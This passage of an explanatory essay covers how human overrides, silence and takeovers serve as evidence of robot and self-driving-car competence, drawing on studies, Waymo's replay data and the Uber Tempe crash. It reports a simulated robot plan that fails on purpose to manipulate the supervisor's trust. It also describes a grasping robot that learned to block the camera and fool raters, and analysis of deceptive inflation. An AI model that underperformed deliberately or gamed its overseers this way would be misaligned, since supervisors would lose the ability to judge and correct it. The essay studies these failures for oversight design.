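where S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For the wine glass, the expression in brackets is 12b − 9. A person who gives the arm a 60 percent chance of success overrides it about 86 percent of the time, and a person who gives it a 90 percent chance overrides it about 14 percent of the time. The arm's real success rate, s, isn't in the formula. It affects overrides only through the successes and failures that the person has already seen.

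The model with trust fitted the data slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), but it had at least three more adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues note that people varied a lot, so trust explains only part of their behaviour.

They then compared two arms. One planned its order using the trust model, inferring the person's trust from whether they stepped in. It cleared the bottles first and the glass last. The other ignored trust and went for the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Both arms succeeded at everything they tried. In an online experiment with 201 people, the arm that started with bottles had 54 percent fewer overrides on the can and 31 percent fewer on the glass. With a real arm and 20 people, it had no overrides on the can and 71 percent fewer on the glass.

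A robot that estimated its competence from overrides would conclude that the arm that started with bottles was better at handling wine glasses, although both arms were equally skilled. Here the extra trust was deserved, and the overrides it prevented would have been mistakes. But starting with bottles would also make supervisors less likely to override an arm that is bad with glasses, because picking up plastic bottles shows little about whether an arm can grip a thin stem.

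Suppose an arm drops nine glasses in ten, and 100 supervisors each watch it reach for a glass for the first time. If they have seen nothing else and give it a 60 percent chance of success, about 86 step in and 13 glasses break. If three easy successes have raised that estimate to 90 percent, only 14 step in and 77 glasses break. An override rate of 14 percent is also below the 15 percent threshold at which Basich and colleagues let their simulated car drive through town unsupervised.

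A company could produce the same effect by accident if it gave a new robot its easiest jobs first. To detect it, the designers would have to log what each supervisor had seen before each decision and sometimes randomize the order of the jobs.

### More trust can lower the score

Chen and colleagues also asked what the arm should do if it fails with the glass 90 percent of the time. Letting it try has an expected score of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person steps in. The best plan is to reach for the glass first, when trust is lowest and the person is most likely to step in.

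If the arm can also fail on purpose, the best plan is to reach for the can first, to test how much the person trusts it. If the person lets it continue, the arm deliberately fails with the bottles to lower their trust, and then reaches for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, better than the −1.65 averaged by a plan designed to maximise trust.

The difference is modest, and it comes from the model rather than from people. Chen and colleagues had also cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so the robot lost little by failing on purpose. More importantly, they gave the planner the arm's failure rate, nine times in ten, in advance. A robot that is still learning how competent it is doesn't have that failure rate, so it can't tell whether its supervisor trusts it too much or too little.

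### Following a guide that had just got lost

In an emergency, a robot's earlier failures may not make people more careful, although the trust model assumes they do. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had 26 people follow a guide robot and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. The robot had guided half of the participants badly a few minutes earlier, but all 26 followed its directions in the emergency.

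In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took some people into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. During the fire, it pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. The whole project had 42 volunteers, most of them students. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

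This striking result doesn't show that everyone trusts a faulty robot, because only 13 people had seen the bad guidance. If one person in five would reject such a robot, a group of 13 would still all follow it about 5 percent of the time. There was also smoke in the hallway they had entered through, which gave them a good reason to try another exit. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers calling the finding "preliminary evidence".

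Other settings have produced different results. Georgia Tech reports that people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may increase trust, perhaps because people shift responsibility to the robot. But in a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd rather than the robot.

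The participants in the smoke were also taking directions from a robot rather than supervising one, so their behaviour is evidence about f, the false approval rate, only by analogy. It suggests that designers shouldn't count on a recent failure to make people watch a robot more closely, especially when those people are under pressure.

### Stricter with the better arm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that people missed more of a poor robot's mistakes than a good one's. The researchers had expected the opposite, since trust in a good robot might make people lenient.

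Wang and colleagues asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm onto a better path at any time. If nobody had touched it, the arm would have succeeded in 25 percent of attempts for half of the participants and 75 percent for the rest. The last row of the table shows the results of applying the approval formula to the rates measured in the study.

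| | Poor arm | Good arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate if nobody interferes (s) | 25% | 75% |
| Successful attempts that people left alone (h) | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Failing attempts that people left alone (f) | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| All attempts that people left alone (a) | 33% | 68% |

People missed four times as many of the failures when watching the poor arm as when watching the good one. They also needlessly corrected the good arm five times as often as the poor one. When the arm moved in a direct or easily readable way, people stepped in earlier for the good arm, with about 15 percent of its path left, compared with less than 5 percent for the poor one.

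Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good arm and react to any sign of an error, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness as an explanation, even though the poor arm needed pushing in 48 of its 64 attempts.

These supervisors were far more informative than the testers who approved dangerous commands for Anthropic, with a gap h − f of about 0.87 for either arm. They also had better reasons to pay attention, because the researchers told them that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. Even so, the 50-point difference between the arms shrank to 35 points in the record. The supervisors' standards changed with the arm's skill, so a robot that corrected its log with one fixed pair of values for h and f would get at least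 one of the arms wrong.

The results may be consistent with those from the table-clearing study. Chen's participants had to decide whether to step in as the arm began to reach, and they never saw it fail in the main experiments. Wang's participants could watch an error develop before they acted. Trust may matter most when people have to decide before they can see whether anything is wrong.

### A formula for stepping in

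Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, combine expectations, stakes and effort in one formula. They assume that a supervisor compares the action they would take themselves with the action they expect from the robot:

P(override) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

An action's value is how well the task is expected to go after it. The constant c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. The supervisor must decide before seeing what the robot does next, so the middle term comes from their mental model of the robot.

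Suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 2 units more than what they expect from the robot. If c is 1, the chance of an override is Φ(1), or 84 percent. It falls to 16 percent if awkward controls raise c to 3, or if c stays at 1 but the supervisor comes to expect an action from the robot that is 2 units better. The robot's real action could be the same in all three cases, so misplaced trust or awkward controls can produce a low override rate just as a competent robot can.

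Korkmaz and Bıyık use the formula to train a robot by adjusting two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the supervisor's expectations of it. Because the formula gives a probability for silence as well as for an override, the robot learns from both. In one test, a real arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three supervised attempts.

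Ten people also supervised the arm in the same task. They took over about 30 to 40 percent of the time. The formula predicted their overrides better than either a rule that always predicted "no override" or an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two limits. The formula accounts only for the current situation, although people often wait to see whether a robot recovers. It also assumes the supervisor's mental model is accurate. I expect the second limit to matter more for a robot that learns competence, because a supervisor who trusts a robot too much has, by definition, an inaccurate model of it.

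Korkmaz and Bıyık, like the two 2026 studies discussed next, train the robot's actions rather than an estimate of where it may act alone. Their findings about when people step in also apply to such an estimate, but their training methods may not.

### Overrides after stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studies the waiting that Korkmaz and Bıyık leave out. Eight people who already knew how to steer a robot by remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, including lifting an object. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps.

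To find out what triggered the overrides, the researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task, along with a value function that estimates how close the arm is to finishing. They first compared the arm's action at each step with the expert's. The arm's actions looked about equally good whether or not a person took over at that step. Then they measured progress as the change in the arm's estimated value over several steps. Before overrides, progress had typically stalled or reversed. People were reacting to a stretch without progress rather than to a single bad action.

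Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that gives an override a higher probability if progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold and a lower one otherwise. They tested the rule on data they hadn't used to fit it.

| Rule for predicting overrides | Predictions that were right | Real overrides that it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| The current action is bad | 11.4% | 44.9% |
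| Random guessing at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, with about twice the precision of guessing, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong. It did better at comparing learning methods. When the researchers used it as a simulated supervisor, it ranked six methods in the same order as four real supervisors did. A designer could use it to test software, but not to explain reliably why somebody stepped in at a particular moment. The comparison of rules didn't include Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, which accounts for expectations and effort.

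The experiment's design may have strengthened the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants took over when they judged the arm unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If the researchers also told them to do this, the participants were partly following instructions.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found that people stepped in for similar reasons with a different robot, though. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored tunnels. Participants said they stepped in when it stopped, got close to a wall or returned to places it had already explored. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. With a novice's help, the robot did not cover significantly more area than it did alone. In one of the four tunnels, it did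 better alone than with help from any group. Only five of the participants were experts, and each person could step in only once per tunnel.

If stalling triggers overrides, an override record partly measures how busy a robot looks. A delivery robot waiting at the kerb for a safe gap may look stuck for so long that its supervisor takes over, and the wait is logged as a failure. A competence model trained on these responses could favour haste, because a robot that sets off promptly into too small a gap doesn't stall. We don't know how strong this effect would be on a street, because nothing in the simulated tasks was dangerous, and a supervisor who sees a van coming presumably won't wait for the robot to stall.

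### Corrections that don't help

An override is also unreliable evidence that the person can do better than the robot. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the person's action was better than the arm's, by the expert's measure, in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. The low end of that range is close to the 50 percent expected from choosing between the two actions at random.

During takeovers, people's actions led on average to a path to the goal 3.16 times as long as the expert's, compared with 1.91 times when people demonstrated the whole task. About 30 percent of takeovers left the arm further from success than it was when the person took control.

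These numbers may make the participants look slightly worse than they were. They steered the arm with a small hand controller while watching two camera views, and they couldn't rotate the gripper. Some may also have had a different plan that would have worked, such as grasping an object from the left when the expert would have grasped it from the right. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, also treats human takeovers as mixed in quality.

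When a competence-aware system chooses between levels of autonomy, a supervisor's override is limited evidence. It shows that the supervisor preferred manual control at that moment, but not that manual control would have gone better. To compare manual control with autonomy, the robot has to record how takeovers end as well as how often they happen.

Teegavarapu and colleagues designed their training method to account for bad corrections. The arm gets a small bonus for every step that a person controls, which encourages it to explore the places people steer it towards. But the mistake that prompted the takeover comes just before the bonus, so a standard learning algorithm would credit the mistake with some of the bonus and teach the arm to repeat it. The researchers prevent this by keeping two estimates of value, one with the bonus and one without, and using only the second to judge what comes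 next.

Two arms had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in one task. The method succeeded in 50 percent of attempts, while the best comparison method never completed the task. On a second task, which involved pouring coffee beans, the method succeeded in 70 percent of attempts compared with 30 percent, though each method had only ten attempts.

The arm also gets a reward whenever it actually finishes the task. As overrides become rarer, this reward outweighs the bonus, so bad advice does little lasting harm. A robot that learns how competent it is only from its supervisor has no such reward, so the errors from bad overrides stay in its estimate.

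### Late overrides and misplaced blame

People sometimes wait too long for a robot to recover before stepping in. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, studied what a robot learns when that happens. They tested their method on simulated cars and a simulated humanoid rather than on arms, but the problem is the same for any robot that a person can interrupt.

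In their model, the supervisor adds up the robot's errors over a recent window of time and steps in when the total exceeds a threshold, α. The threshold is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one. A serious enough error exceeds either threshold immediately.

Suppose a car begins to drift off its path at step 1, and its error grows by one unit per step. An attentive supervisor with a threshold of 3 takes over at step 4, and a distracted one with a threshold of 10 takes over at step 11. Now suppose the software marks the five steps up to and including each override as bad and everything earlier as good. With the attentive supervisor, it marks the whole drift as bad. With the distracted one, it marks steps 7 to 11 as bad and steps 1 to 6 as good, so the car learns to avoid large errors but not the small ones that lead to them.

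A longer window includes the start of the drift, but it also marks any good driving before the drift as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried marking all 30 steps before an override as bad, which worked poorly. Some errors never trigger an override. If the supervisor considers only the last 30 steps, a car that adds 0.3 units of error per step would never reach a threshold of 10.

One solution is to ask the supervisor how late each override was. The scale runs from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash or a takeover that came too late to prevent one. Supervisors can give these ratings afterwards, so they don't have to answer while driving.

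The software then compares pairs of driving segments. Suppose one segment ended in an override when the supervisor's threshold was 3, and another passed without an override when the threshold was 2. The first must contain more error, because its total went above 3 while the other's stayed below 2. From many such pairs, the software learns an error score for each action in each situation. Actions that often appear before overrides but rarely in segments without one get high scores, wherever they fall in the window. The software then trains the car to copy the supervisor's driving and avoid actions with high error scores, even in situations where the supervisor never took control.

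Zhu and colleagues compared this method with several others on three simulated roads, with people as supervisors. One of the others, HG-DAgger, copies what people do during takeovers and ignores when they take over. Another, EIL, also treats the moments before a takeover as bad and driving that is far in time from any takeover as good, so it counts a lack of intervention as approval.

| | Delay-aware method | HG-DAgger | EIL |
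|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance travelled (simulator units) | 928 | 510 | 130 |
| Highway: runs that ended in a crash or off the road | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout: runs completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Roundabout: runs that ended in a crash or off the road | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection: runs completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Intersection: runs that ended in a crash or off the road | 40% | 45% | 44% |

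On the highway, the car that treated silence as approval drove the fastest and never finished a run safely. Zhu and colleagues explain that late overrides had made its cost estimate too low. But on the other two roads, the same approach crashed no more often than simple copying. Besides traffic, the roads differed in the number of overrides in their data, with over 2,200 for the highway and about 800 and 1,000 for the other two.

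In a separate test to isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues trained the simulated humanoid on equal amounts of data from software supervisors that reacted early or late. Its runs failed about three times as often with the most delayed data as with the least delayed.

The method needs good ratings. When the researchers replaced people's ratings with the thresholds they had asked people to aim for, the highway failure rate rose from 34 to 58 percent. A supervisor who never noticed the start of a drift would have trouble saying how late they stepped in. The comparisons alone also weren't enough. Without a second training signal, based on adding random errors to the supervisor's own driving, the car failed in 99 percent of runs.

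Some of the delays occurred without prompting, when people were slow or waited for the car to recover. Zhu and colleagues created others by raising the target threshold as the car improved, assuming that people grow more tolerant of a robot they trust. That assumption may be wrong for some kinds of work, because participants in the study by Wang and colleagues stepped in earlier with the better arm. Those participants saw an arm of fixed skill for one session, and neither study followed a supervisor for months as a robot improved.

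### From actions to competence

A competence-aware system that links each override to the situation at that moment would make the same mistake as the drifting car, and might request supervision only once it was already in trouble. Overrides have the same timing problem when driverless cars are tested in real traffic.

A designer could probably use Zhu's comparisons to find the situations that tend to precede overrides, rather than to train a policy. The designer could then require supervision once one of these situations arises. Nobody has tested this, and it would need enough overrides for each situation.

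Even with better timing, supervisors won't override errors they never notice, so training a robot only to avoid overrides doesn't penalize those errors.

Zhu and colleagues partly filled this gap with runs that nobody supervised. If the car crashed or left the road, the software automatically gave that run the highest rating on the scale. Without those runs, the highway failure rate was 50 percent instead of 34.

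## Test drivers who take over too early or too late

Zhu and colleagues could leave a simulated car alone until it crashed. On a public road, a test driver takes over as soon as a crash looks possible, so nobody can observe what the car would have done. The log contains an override whether the car was about to hit a cyclist or about to brake for one.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, explain it with the example of bail. The court finds out whether a defendant will return for the hearing only if a judge releases that person before trial. An algorithm that learns from court records therefore has outcomes only for people whom some judge was willing to release, and they aren't a random sample. Similarly, a test driver finds out how the car would complete a manoeuvre only by letting the car finish it.

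The delivery robot with the busy supervisor could correct its estimate by giving extra weight to the few rush-hour requests that the supervisor answered. A test car can't do this at a junction where every driver takes over, because its log has no finished crossings there. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the data include everything the experts knew. It proposes using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing outcomes. For a test car, this could mean counting a takeover as a failure if almost every driver takes over in the same situation. That is reasonable if the drivers all see the same danger, but they might also share a needless worry or be following a company rule. Drivers also don't always agree, as the two safety drivers in Basich and colleagues' study showed.

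### Ten overrides, two explanations

The table uses invented numbers for two cars that each attempt 100 manoeuvres. One is a good car with a cautious driver, and the other is a bad car with an inattentive driver.

| | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good car, cautious driver: override | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good car, cautious driver: no override | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Bad car, inattentive driver: override | 0 | 10 | 10 |
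| Bad car, inattentive driver: no override | 70 | 20 | 90 |

Without intervention, the good car would succeed 98 times and the bad car 70 times, but both logs contain ten overrides. In the approval formula, the cautious driver has h = 0.92 and f = 0, the inattentive driver has h = 1 and f = 0.67, and a is 0.90 for both.

Recording how the uninterrupted manoeuvres ended would help a lot. The good car succeeded in 90 out of 90 and the bad car in 70 out of 90. Both figures are still too high, because the drivers removed some of the failures. But the cars can be told apart even without knowing how each car's ten overridden manoeuvres would have ended, because the good car's success rate must lie between 90 and 100 percent and the bad car's between 70 and 80 percent.

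However, somebody has to recognise the bad car's 20 failures, and a log that records only crashes could miss all of them. Such failures are easier to miss than a defendant's absence from court, because a car can pass much too close to a cyclist without anyone recording it.

### Replaying takeovers in simulation

Waymo estimates what would have happened without a takeover by simulating what its car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. It also covers 65,000 miles driven with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

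Each simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The driving software receives the recorded sensor data and continues driving for a few seconds. Schwall and colleagues used the software version the car was running at the time. A newer version could have given misleadingly good results, because Waymo had improved it using these same takeovers.

At first, everyone else on the road moves exactly as they did after the real takeover. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of them, the researchers count no contact, but if it does, the recording may be misleading. In one hypothetical example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind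 drives through it, though a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

In such cases, the researchers replace the recording with a model of how people try to avoid a collision. The simulated person takes some time to react to an unexpected event and can brake or swerve only so hard. Waymo calibrated these models with data from real crashes and near-crashes, and uses different ones for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Because the models are used only when the recorded paths overlap, they can remove contacts from the count but will seldom add any.

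Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, and simulations predicted another 27 if the operators had not taken over. A safety record without the simulated contacts would have made the cars look much safer than they were. In two of the real contacts, the operator had taken over before the impact, and the simulation suggested a worse collision without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues used the simulated versions of those two, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake or violation by another road user. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated.

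Counting takeovers would have been misleading in the opposite direction. More than 99.9 percent of disengagements, meaning any switch out of automated mode, led to no contact in simulation. Since 29 did lead to simulated contact, there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. A competence model that treated each disengagement as a failure would record over 600 times as many failures as there were real and simulated contacts combined.

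This doesn't mean the operators were wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Waymo states that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety. Contact is also a narrow definition of failure that would exclude the school bus incident in Austin.

For the two invented cars, a perfect replay would show that only two of the cautious driver's ten overrides prevented a failure, while all ten of the inattentive driver's did. A company that graded drivers by the share of their takeovers that were necessary would therefore prefer the inattentive one. A company that uses replays also has to search for failures that nobody interrupted.

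### How far to trust the replay

Schwall and colleagues call their simulations informative but not definitive. Some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and some takeovers that looked unnecessary might have prevented a real collision, for example if the other driver had been distracted. Each simulated person reacts in only one way, so a slightly different response time could change the result. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check them.

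In one of the eight most serious cases, another vehicle was driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. In simulation, the Waymo car braked to a complete stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The researchers had assumed from the other driver's behavior that this person was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed an alert driver who swerved, the simulation might have shown no contact.

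The method probably works best for late takeovers, because there is little left to simulate. After an early takeover, the danger may take several more seconds to develop or disappear, and predictions of what people will do become less reliable over that time.

The driverless miles can be used to check the simulations, since nobody in the car can take over. With operators on board, Waymo counted 46 contacts, real and simulated, in 6.1 million miles, about one every 133,000 miles. At that rate, we would expect about half a contact in 65,000 driverless miles. There was one, when another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. That is consistent with the simulations, but one contact would also be consistent with a rate several times higher or lower. Waymo's driverless fleet has driven far more miles since then, so the company could now repeat the check with enough data.

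Even a perfect simulator can replay only the takeovers that drivers make. Waymo chose test drivers with good driving records, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Another company's drivers might take over less often because they paid less attention.

### Nineteen minutes without a takeover

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes without the test driver taking over. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, as reconstructed in the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

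| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Classes her as an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
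| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |

The car detected the woman early enough to stop. But whenever its software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into its lane. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, because Uber wanted to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms and expected the driver to deal with real emergencies. The driver got no warning when that second began.

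The driver's phone was streaming a television show. An inward-facing camera showed that she looked down towards where she had put the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

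A competence model learning from this trip would have scored the 19 minutes without an override as good driving. Some of it probably was, but whenever the driver was looking at her phone, the log would have been the same whether the car was driving well or badly. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. But investigators found no evidence that Uber had looked at any video of her before the crash, so nobody can say how many of those runs she actually supervised.

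The takeover 0.02 seconds before impact is misleading too. The car travels about 35 centimetres in that time. In a count of overrides, it looks the same as a takeover that prevented a collision, or one for a plastic bag in the road. It also came several seconds after the mistakes began, like the late overrides in Zhu's experiments.

Takeovers can also cause crashes. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars. In one, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. We don't know whether the software would have done better, because the operator had taken over.

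### Why a better car gets less supervision

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause, and called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited earlier research to explain that people become worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rare. It concluded that humans in general are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

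That makes silence harder to interpret as a car improves. In the formula, s and f rise together, so the log looks better both because the car fails less often and because the driver misses more of its failures. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with robot arms. People missed fewer of the good arm's mistakes, but that arm still failed in a quarter of its attempts, often enough to keep people alert. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and a driver could go through many shifts without having to prevent a crash.

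The driver was watching a television show, which is worse than letting her attention drift, and the NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear case of deliberate distraction. Her behaviour alone can't show what was normal, but other operators also broke the rule against phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking it, even though it seldom checked the videos. A few months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second person in each car.

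Uber later brought back the second person and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and reports to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. A competence model could use the same data to ignore any stretch of road that the driver wasn't watching. This would have removed much of the false evidence from the Tempe trip, but a camera can't detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

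Simulation can also help with takeovers that never happened. Volvo, which built the car, tested whether its emergency braking would have prevented the crash if Uber's system hadn't switched it off. It simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three. Varying her movements shows how much the result depends on them, which Waymo can't learn from a single response per person. But Volvo knew which moment to simulate because someone had died. Finding the failures in 19 quiet minutes would require checking every minute.

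### What California has stopped counting

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements every year. Its rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the latest results in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The DMV warned that the reports weren't designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

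The DMV replaced this requirement in rules finalized on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others will be phased in. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) confirms that companies no longer have to file disengagement reports. They must instead report system failures that lead a test driver to take over, hard braking during tests, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and miles driven.

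In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The industry had opposed expanding the reports. The DMV's earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* mentions complaints that companies would have to report too many deactivations unrelated to safety.

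Companies have an interest in reporting less, but Waymo's replays support their criticism, since almost none of its disengagements would have led to contact. The comparison isn't exact, because Waymo counted every disengagement and the state's rule covered only some. The DMV now describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, which is broader than the rule's wording.

Under the narrower wording, somebody had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, but nobody could see what would have happened without them. Uber asked its drivers to make a similar judgement. After a takeover, a tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, and the driver pressed one for a possible hazard or the other for odd but harmless behaviour. Two companies with equally good cars could easily report different numbers of takeovers if one had more nervous drivers.

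The new measures depend less on drivers' judgement, but they may miss some of the most useful takeovers. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. If an attentive driver had braked for the pedestrian, the old rule would have required a report, because the takeover was clearly needed for safety. The new rule requires a report only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. Its definition of a malfunction includes degraded performance, so it might cover a car that can't recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but a company could argue that the system was working as designed. The hard-braking rule wouldn't have covered this case, because it applies only to braking in autonomous mode and Uber's software held back the brakes.

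California also requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary-sized car without one. At the combined rate of real and simulated contacts in Waymo's data, a car would have about a 69 percent chance of driving that far without a contact. At three times that rate, the chance would be about 32 percent, so a clean record over 50,000 miles is weak evidence of competence. The state also asks for a broader description of why the car is safe.

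The DMV was probably right to drop the raw count of disengagements. It could have asked companies to replay their safety-related takeovers in simulation and report how many would have ended badly if the driver hadn't intervened. This would have kept the cases in which a driver prevented a crash, but the DMV would have needed a way to check each company's simulator.

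## Simulated robots that satisfied the supervisor and failed the task

A misleading log of takeovers gives engineers the wrong idea of a car without changing how it drives. But when engineers train a robot on people's responses, its behaviour shifts towards whatever people approve, so any kinds of failure they approve become more common.

### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught simulated robots by asking people which of two attempts looked better. A robot starts by moving at random. Raters watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward predictor then learns scores that explain their choices:

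P(rater prefers clip A) = S(score of A − score of B)

S is the same curve as in the table-clearing study, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so when one clip scores a point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. While the raters keep judging new clips, the robot practises by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to raise its predicted score.

The method usually worked. With 700 comparisons from people, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. It also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with less than an hour of a rater's time.

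OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot trained on a grasping task put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture from one viewpoint, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. They preferred those clips, so the predictor gave the pose a high score and training made it more frequent. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

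OpenAI doesn't say how often the hand did this or how many raters it fooled, so the example is an anecdote about one task. OpenAI could add the lines only after someone had noticed the trick.

The anecdote exposes a weakness in f, the false approval rate. Suppose raters accept 2 percent of ordinary failed grasps and 90 percent of those where the hand blocks the view. If blocked views make up 1 percent of failures before training, f is about 3 percent, and the raters look excellent. If training raises blocked views to 80 percent of failures, f becomes 72 percent, although the raters judge exactly as they did before. A company that measured its supervisors' f before training could not rely on that figure afterwards.

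### When looking successful pays

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general analysis of what happens when raters see only part of a scene. In its model, a rater fills in the hidden part from their own beliefs and judges an attempt by its average value under those beliefs. The paper shows that ordinary training, given unlimited comparisons, favours the behaviour that looks most valuable to the rater, so true value matters only as far as the rater can see or guess it.

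Suppose the hand succeeds with probability p when it really tries to grasp the object in full view of the rater, and that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. When the hand blocks the view, the rater believes with probability q that it is holding the object. The average apparent value is then p for trying to grasp and q for blocking the view, so training favours blocking whenever q is greater than p. Early in training, p might be 0.2 and q 0.6. The white lines brought q close to zero.

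More practice at grasping would also help, since it would raise p above q. But a hand that has learned to block the view gets little practice at grasping, so p may stay low.

Lang and colleagues distinguish two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the robot's behaviour looks better to the rater than the truly best behaviour would, and makes the rater overestimate the result by more. In *overjustification*, the robot accepts a worse result so that the rater underestimates it less. They prove that if the best-looking behaviour looks better than the truly best one but gives a worse result, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the rater, but it doesn't assume that the robot intends to deceive.

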